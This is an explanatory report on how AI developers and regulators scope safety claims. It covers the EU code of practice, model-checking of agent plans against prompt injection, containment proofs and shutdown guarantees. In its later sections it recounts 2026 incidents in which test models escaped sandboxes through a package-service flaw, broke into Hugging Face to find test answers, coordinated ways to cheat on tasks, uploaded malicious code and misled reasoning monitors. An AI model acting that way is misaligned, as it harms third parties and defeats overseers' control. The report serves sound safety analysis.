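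Graded claims can also record gradual change. Between February and August, Anthropic became less sure about automated research but did not conclude that any model had crossed the threshold. A report limited to "crossed" or "not crossed" would have been the same both times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the main aim of the reports as complete candour about the overall risk. He thinks the August report was, on the whole, more candid than he expected, though he found several of its arguments less reassuring than he had hoped.

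None of this helps much if "low" can mean anything. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check a developer's overall rating against events, but the smaller predictions behind it can be checked. Anthropic had predicted that effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and in February it compared this with what had happened. The staff survey also contained a checkable prediction, that nobody would turn Opus 4.6 into a substitute for a junior researcher within three months. In its review, published about three months later, METR accepted a conclusion that the survey had failed to support, partly because there had been no credible report of such automation.

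## The EU code of practice: which users and conditions a claim must cover

Anthropic wrote its own thresholds and later reworded them. In the European Union, developers also have to deal with a code of practice written by others, which describes in some detail the users and conditions a safety assessment has to cover.

A universal claim means little until someone specifies which users and conditions it covers. "No user can get a working attack out of this model" could be about members of the public typing ordinary requests, or about a state that fine-tunes the model with methods nobody has invented yet. A developer might be able to support the claim about the public, but could not support the one about the state.

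The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security, drafted by independent experts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

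### What signatories must do

The code contains no temporal logic, so the table is an interpretation.

| Requirement | Paths it includes | Paths it leaves out | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Runs of several versions, including ones with few or no safeguards | Every run that testers did not make | A record of effort |
| Elicitation | Methods within reach of the misusers in the developer's scenarios | Misusers who appear in no scenario | A record of effort, with a minimum standard |
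| Safety margin | Later improvements, missed methods, safeguards that fail | Anything whose effect exceeds the margin | A bound |
| Risk acceptance | Paths that lead to an identified risk | Risks that nobody identified | A bound on risk, which the developer chooses |
| Updates after release | Changes that come to light | Changes the developer has no reason to suspect | A record of effort and a fresh bound |

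None of these requires proof of absence. A recital comes close by letting signatories use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule out a risk, but that is an exemption for easy cases.

The rules on evaluation cover both of the trees that an inability argument needs. Testers must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Before release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report has to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's capabilities, so a developer can't report only on the product as sold. The code mentions large samples and statistical power as ways of showing that a test is sound, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but it sets no number of runs.

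The code requires testers eliciting a model's capabilities to at least match the abilities of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the tools and software that the developer expects people to use with the model. If testers fail to elicit a capability, that result carries over to users when users have no moves the testers lacked. The code's requirement is close to this condition but weaker, because two equally able teams may try different things, and a million users will try more things than either team.

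A larger weakness is that developers write the scenarios. The code calls only for an "appropriate" number of them in appropriate detail, so they include a state with a private collection of software flaws only if the developer thinks to add one. The code is much more specific about protecting a model's weights from theft, where it describes a non-state attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Developers don't have to use that description when they test for misuse, but it would help if they did, because a critic could then try to refute the claim with the same budget.

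The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published accounts of their elicitation against this standard. One practice it records is reporting whether a model succeeds at least once in five attempts at weapons-related tasks. Five attempts are better than one, but a persistent attacker can make many more.

The safety margin has to allow for under-elicitation, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and circumvented safeguards. It is the only one of these requirements that can cover a method nobody has thought of, because it limits the size of the effect without requiring the cause to be identified. The developer again chooses how large the margin should be and has to justify the choice.

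Developers also decide what risk is acceptable. They define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and explain why their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They may express their risk estimate as a probability or as a word such as "moderate", which has the same problem as Anthropic's "low". However, the code puts the burden of proof on signatories, who may go ahead only if they have determined that the risk is acceptable, so inconclusive evidence is not enough.

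At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model passes the top tier has to define a higher one. The developer therefore always claims that the model lacks some level of capability, however capable models become.

Under the code, a developer can also skip parts of the process, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. A model already on the market when the code appeared can serve as the earlier model without having been through the full process, if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Comparing the two models' scores has the same flaw as comparing gpt-oss with o3, because each score is a lower bound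 on what the model can do.

### A fine-tuning method that appears after release

Suppose a model becomes dangerous if someone can get it to score at least 60% on a set of tasks. Before its release in January, testers get it to 35%. The developer adds 15 points for methods the testers may have missed and concludes that no one can get it above 50%. In June, a university group publishes a cheap fine-tuning method that gets the same model to 70%.

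The weights haven't changed since January, so the path to 70% existed then, but nobody knew it. Whether the developer was wrong depends on what it had claimed.

| Claim in January | Position in June |
|---|---|
| No one will ever get above 50% | False, and already false in January |
| No one can get above 50% with methods published so far | Still true, because the new method is out of scope |
| No one can get above 50% with reasonably foreseeable methods | False if the method was foreseeable, otherwise still true |
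| The risk is acceptable on present evidence, with a margin of 15 points | Possibly justified in January, and now due for revision |

The code leads developers towards the last of these. A Model Report must state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would fail, and the developer must update the report if it learns that something has materially undermined that justification. The Future of Life Institute's copy lists a large improvement in evaluation methods among the grounds for an update, along with serious incidents, near misses and new tools.

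If the new method had reached only 45%, the result would have been within the margin. At 55%, the model would still be five points below the danger level, but the developer's ceiling of 50% would be wrong, so the report would still need revising. Updating the report does not excuse an overconfident claim. A developer who had written "no one will ever get above 50%" should admit that this was false.

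The consequences depend on how the developer released the model. If it runs on the developer's servers and users can't fine-tune it, the inability claim has failed but the claim about deployment paths may still hold. If the weights are public, anyone can apply the method. The code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses, but neither affects copies people have already downloaded.

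The duty to update has roughly the form AG(grounds → AF updated), so a developer doesn't have to update until it has grounds. To make it more likely that they will find grounds, signatories must monitor their models after release, for instance by watching public forums, and give outside evaluators access to a version with few safeguards. Once a developer is aware of a problem, it should finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed deadline. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions that include models whose capabilities have not changed. In the example, a developer could argue that the model's capabilities have not changed because the weights are the same, but they have changed if an attacker's budget includes what the attacker knows.

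### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

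The Commission first used the powers that same month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents from both companies that had got out of test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Its questions to developers include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

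No formal investigation had begun by December 6. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or delay until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

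It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. In a legal analysis for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that its definition of a provider also depends on putting a model on the market. On that reading, the obligations cover none of the paths open to a model still in testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

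The code supports the broader reading, since signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The case for the exemption seems strongest when a company never releases the model. If the company does release it, a duty to assess risk that began only on release day would make little sense, because most of the assessment has to happen earlier. The gap in coverage before release is also a problem for elicitation, in which testers remove safeguards from models that are not yet on the market.

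California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves more of the scope to companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what they say. One choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed developers' frameworks should be. For now, each company largely decides which users and conditions its claims cover. This makes companies hard to compare, but outsiders can hold each one to its own wording. According to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties still begin with deployment, but the law reaches internal use indirectly through risk assessments. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law explicitly names development as a trigger.

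### Whether "foreseeable" is enough

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test for "foreseeable harms". There are good reasons to limit claims to those harms. Nobody can list or test unforeseeable conditions, so a law that required claims about them would either keep every capable model off the market or lead companies to sign statements they did not believe. A limited claim is also easier to refute, because if a developer names the misusers, the methods and the date, a critic needs to find only one path within those limits that contradicts it.

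The objection is that the worst cases may be ones nobody foresaw. Few people who assessed language models before chain-of-thought prompting would have allowed for how much it added to the models' capabilities. A limit based on what a developer actually foresaw would also reward developers for not looking. The word "reasonably" partly addresses this by bringing in what a competent developer would have expected. But then somebody at the AI Office has to know the field well enough to judge what that is, and the drafters doubted that anyone had the time. They wrote that scanning the frontier of AI development was nobody's job there, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit. They also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

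The code makes some provision for surprises. Signatories must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and the safety margin can absorb an unforeseen improvement if it is small enough.

Everything else depends on revising the claim in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone publishes a method whose effect exceeds the margin. Over five years, the chance of at least one such method is 41%. A developer that hosts the model and can withdraw it within two weeks of publication leaves the public exposed for up to two weeks. If the weights are public, the exposure never ends. A claim limited to foreseeable conditions may therefore be enough for the hosted model but not for the open one, whose developer needs a much larger margin or a reason to think that no such method exists. Even for the hosted model, two weeks is too long if an attack takes only days and cannot be undone.

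## Model-checked agent plans and the 2026 test escapes: what a proof over every path covers

A claim limited to foreseeable conditions does not cover the paths nobody foresaw. A proof can cover them, but it requires a complete diagram, which no one has for a frontier model in open-ended use. Some of the software around a model is much simpler. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may write its plan as a short program before it acts, and the software that carries out its actions is an ordinary program. Engineers can draw a diagram of either program and prove claims about every path in it.

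### Checking a plan before it runs

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses CTL to check agents' plans. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. The reading model handles untrusted text such as emails but has no tools, so hidden instructions may corrupt its answers but can't add steps to the plan. CaMeL checks each tool call as the plan runs, and CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before any of it runs.

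Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The planning model writes a three-step plan: fetch the messages in a shared channel, have the reading model find Bob's email address in them, and send him a message. CaMeLoT turns this into a diagram with five states, one for each step plus a start and an end. It labels the states with facts such as which tools the agent has called and where each piece of data came from. The address counts as tainted because an attacker could have planted a false one in the channel.

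One of the policies is AG(message sent → recipient trusted). The model checker nuXmv finds that the plan violates it and returns the path that leads to the violation. CaMeLoT describes this path in plain English to the planning model, which writes a new plan. The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the planning model uses up its permitted repairs.

This plan has only one path, but many plans contain loops or "if" statements. CaMeLoT ignores their conditions and allows either outcome, so its diagram has paths that the real plan could never take. A rule that holds on every path in the diagram also holds on every path the plan can take, just as inability on all elicitation paths guarantees safety on a smaller set. CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan because of the extra paths, but they can't make it accept a plan that breaks a rule about every path.

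The researchers compared the two systems on 97 tasks, without attacks, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. On 22 of the tasks, the plan was allowed but didn't do what the user wanted. On the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a plan over something nobody can know in advance, such as who has access to a file when the agent uses it. CaMeLoT therefore supplements CaMeL's checks.

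In a second experiment, the researchers wrote seven rules for an agent on a computer security team and one unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so this result is weak evidence of how often agents write such plans.

### When the formula is wrong

One of the seven rules requires human approval before drastic steps such as cutting a computer off from the network, but the formula requires only that the agent has *requested* approval. In the plan the researchers treat as safe, the agent requests approval and then cuts the computer off without checking the answer. This plan satisfies the formula but breaks the rule, unless the approval tool itself stops the plan when somebody refuses.

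*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that the bottleneck in verifying agents is specification, which means turning a requirement into a formula. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of plain-English descriptions into a formal planning language.

CaMeLoT makes the translation easier by having the language model choose from fixed templates, which ordinary code then turns into CTL. In a test on the 97 tasks, every formula was well formed, but for 12 tasks the language model didn't identify exactly the actions the task required. A model checker can't detect that kind of mistake, because it checks the plan only against the formula.

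A rule can also be correct but incomplete. An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of the form "never do this". Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to the evidence for most of the field's main claims. But it suggests that when a system tells an agent why its plan failed, the agent's next plan may exploit a gap in the rules.

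### What linear-time logic would miss

Nikolaou and colleagues remark that linear-time logic would have been enough for their examples. A linear-time formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if every path of the system does. In effect, the formula has one A at the front. For many CTL formulas that contain only A's, including all seven of the security team's rules, deleting the A's therefore gives a linear-time formula with the same meaning.

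| Requirement | CTL | Linear-time logic |
|---|---|---|
| Messages go only to trusted recipients | AG(sent → trusted) | G(sent → trusted) |
| Every ticket that the agent opens is eventually closed | AG(opened → AF closed) | G(opened → F closed) |
| After checking the transactions, the agent can still change the password | AG(checked → EF changed) | No equivalent |

The last row also comes from *CaMeLoT*, so the remark is not quite right. A user asks the agent to check some bank transactions and to change the password if any look suspicious. AF would be wrong here because the agent only has to be able to change the password, not always change it.

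A simple system shows why linear-time logic can't express this. Suppose a running machine can, at each step, either keep running or switch off for good. AG EF off is true, because the machine can switch off at any point. If we remove the arrow to "off", the only path left is the one where the machine runs for ever, which was also a path in the original system. Any linear-time formula that was true of all the original paths is therefore still true, but AG EF off is now false. So no linear-time formula is equivalent to AG EF off. Linear-time logic can't distinguish a machine whose off switch is never pressed from a machine with no off switch.

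Checking an EF claim requires a more accurate diagram, because extra paths can make a false claim look true. CaMeLoT treats "if a transaction looks suspicious" as a free choice, so its diagram always contains a path on which the agent changes the password. If the planning model had written a condition that no transaction could meet, the agent would never change the password, but CaMeLoT would still accept the plan.

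### Whether a model can always be withdrawn

A developer may want to promise that it can withdraw an AI model if something goes wrong. Let w mean that nobody can run the model any more. At the time of release, EF w means only that the developer could withdraw the model at that point. AG EF w means that withdrawal remains possible at every point on every path.

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off at any time. The CTL formula AG EF w may still be true after the developer publishes the weights, even though publishing them seems irreversible. Everyone who downloaded a copy might choose to delete it, and E requires only one path on which that happens, however unlikely.

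The developer needs the stronger claim AG⟨⟨developer⟩⟩F w, which uses the strategy brackets of alternating-time logic. It means that, at every point on every path, the developer can bring about withdrawal whatever anyone else does. The claim is false once a stranger has a copy of the model. For a hosted model, it holds only if nobody can steal the weights, so promising that a model can be withdrawn is partly a claim about security.

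US lawmakers have proposed making something like this a legal duty. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. A developer probably could not comply for a model whose weights it had already published.

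AG EF w means that withdrawing the model always remains possible, and it is true even if the developer ignores every warning. A promise to withdraw the model after a warning would need the form AG(warning → AF w), the same form as OpenAI's rule for pausing training runs.

Evidence for AG EF w is also hard to gather. If staff switch the model off in a drill, they prove EF w only for the conditions of that drill. AG EF w requires a route to shutdown from every reachable state, including any in which an intruder has locked the staff out. Adding a transition to "off" that the real system lacks would make the claim look true, so a proof may use only shutdown routes that are known to work.

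### Proofs that assume nothing about the model

CaMeLoT has to check every new plan. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead prove a property of the framework, the software that carries out an agent's actions, and they only have to prove it once. They treat the model as a source of arbitrary choices, so the proof covers any action the framework will accept at each step and doesn't depend on what the model is likely to do.

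Suppose an agent can read files and send emails, and its framework checks each address against a list of allowed ones before sending. Engineers can prove that no email goes to any other address, however clever or badly behaved the model is, because the proof is about the framework's code and not the model.

Moon and Varshney first write a simple description of an agent framework and prove that it produces only permitted effects, whatever sequence of actions it receives. They then prove that every step of the detailed operational model matches a step in the simple description, with the same action and a corresponding effect, and that the detailed step is safe if the simple one is. It follows, step by step, that every path of the detailed model is safe. They applied this method to PocketFlow, a minimalist framework. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and a program called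 Dafny checked the proofs.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework, which Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". They exclude flaws in the operating system, the hardware and the Python software that runs the framework. They also exclude what the model writes, so an agent could still send a lie to an approved address.

A proof covers more of a model's actions than testing does, but testing may cover more of the world around the model. Testers run the real system, with any flaws its operating system has, while the proof leaves those flaws out. If an agent escapes through one of them during a test, the test has covered a situation that the proof did not. Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by how many adversarial situations each covers, with evidence from tests as the weakest and universal proofs as the strongest. Their ranking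 treats anything covered by a test as also covered by a proof, which isn't quite right given such escapes.

AgentVerify also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, and it checks the steps of the surrounding software against linear-time formulas. Dantas and colleagues rate it as having a high risk of bias, a category for early-stage work with problems such as limited testing. They found no approach that was reliable, complete and practical for large systems while also keeping the meaning of the requirements and letting agents do useful work.

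### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend such proofs beyond software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three components: a world model of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities but notes that suitable world models are still hard to build.

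The obvious objection is that the world model may omit a path to disaster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't require a complete model of the world, but it does require one that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, so somebody has to know which effects are relevant.

Even a small chance that the world model omits a dangerous path can matter more than the risk calculated by the verifier. Suppose a proof limits the risk of catastrophe to one in ten million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits such a path and, if the path exists, a 1% chance each year that events take it. The total risk is then about one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the proven figure. Improving the world model could greatly reduce this risk, which a better proof would barely change.

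*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends overestimating what could happen wherever that is feasible. An engineer who isn't sure whether a component can fail includes the failure as a possible step. CaMeLoT handles loops with the same caution. But an engineer who allowed every component to do anything couldn't prove that the system was safe, so engineers have to trust some components.

Another reply is to let the world model improve with experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a world model as they act and keep a simplified version of it for verification. It cites work measuring how far such simplifications depart from what they represent. This approach should help in situations like those an agent has already met, but it offers less protection against a path that no agent has yet taken, which is what the objection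 is mainly about.

### The boundaries that failed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models run without the safeguards that normally block such attacks and try to break into practice systems, so the testers rely on other barriers to protect everyone else.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in what it described as a highly isolated environment. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

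If someone had model-checked a diagram of this environment beforehand, the result would have depended on how they drew the package service. If they had assumed that the service worked as intended, the model checker could have proved that the models would never reach the internet. The proof would have been valid for the diagram, but its conclusion would have been false of the real environment, as the objection predicts. If they had allowed the service to pass on anything at all, the model checker would have returned a path from the models to the internet, and the engineers would have known that they needed another barrier.

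So the incident supports the objection to world models, but it also supports the advice to overestimate. It doesn't show which components engineers should trust. They usually trust a piece of software because many people have used it and nobody has found a serious flaw. Like an inability argument, this relies on evidence from failed searches. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Such a record becomes weaker evidence as models get better at finding flaws.

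Fixing one path doesn't rule out others either. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline in which, weeks before the attack, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. CaMeLoT's model checker examines every path again after each repair. OpenAI had no complete diagram to check, so it could only remove the path it had found.

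OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The test instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left it available. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet.

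A more cautious diagram might not have helped Anthropic. Anthropic wrongly believed that the environment matched the description, and a proof about the description would have relied on the same belief. Checking the real connections before the tests began would have been much more useful than a proof, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

Watching a few runs would probably not have revealed the problem. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 100 would have had a 99.6% chance of including none of them. Four of the six came from a single exercise, in which the made-up target company had the same name as a real website.

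Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar severity. "No other incidents" is a universal claim about past runs, which is easier to support than a claim about the future because the transcripts are finite and already exist. But it still depends on the filters Anthropic used to choose which transcripts to examine closely.

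The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it.

No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox, so a claim that the agents would stay inside it would have been true, but it would have been the wrong claim to make because the agents could do harm through the access they had. For the same reason, a proof that they used only permitted connections would not have protected anyone. AISI had expected the agents to use the internet only for their task, but nothing enforced this. AISI now says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test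 its boundaries".

### Other branches from the same point

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped the attack. In July, Anthropic counted this among its reasons for cautious optimism, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from isolated cases. In branching-time terms, the run proved that the model could stop, but showing that it usually would requires evidence about the other branches.

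Anthropic later explored those branches by restarting the model from particular points in the transcript. The model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. These restarts are a good way to learn more from an incident because they show what else could have happened from the same point. But they sample only some of the branches, and Anthropic has to run them in a simulation, where a model may behave differently.

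These experiments also changed Anthropic's explanation of what had happened. In July it said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought that their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident because Claude Mythos 5 insisted that the environment was simulated. A proof that covers any action the model might take avoids this weakness, because it doesn't rely on the model's account of what it is doing.

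### One run that settled two claims

OpenAI's incident refuted the universal claim that models in the test environment could never reach the internet. The same run proved the existential claim that these models could break into a real company's systems. OpenAI similarly said the incident showed that capabilities seen in tests also apply in real-world settings.

The models probably didn't get out by luck, because they had to find several weaknesses and use them in the right order. OpenAI says they used a substantial amount of computing power to get out, but an attacker would want to know how much, and how often such an attempt succeeds.

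The run also provides little evidence about the deployment paths. The models had reduced refusals and ran without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, so an ordinary user could not have started from the same point. Anthropic likewise found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. But running these as tests did not protect the people whose systems the models attacked. When testers remove safeguards to find out what a model could do, events can actually follow the elicitation paths.

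Being able to shut the models down limited the damage but did not undo it. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype, which it had never intended to release. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm. In Anthropic's most worrying incident, malicious software that Claude had uploaded was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. Withdrawal was possible throughout, so AG EF w could have been true on a path where the harm had already happened.

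The incidents also show how easily testers can reason in a circle. They run a test because they don't know how capable a model is, but they may consider the test safe only because they assume the model can't get out. If the model is as capable as the test is meant to discover, that assumption fails when it matters most. To justify a dangerous-capability test, testers therefore have to show that the barriers on the diagram really exist and would hold even if the model tried every action open to it, rather than rely on the model's inability to get out.
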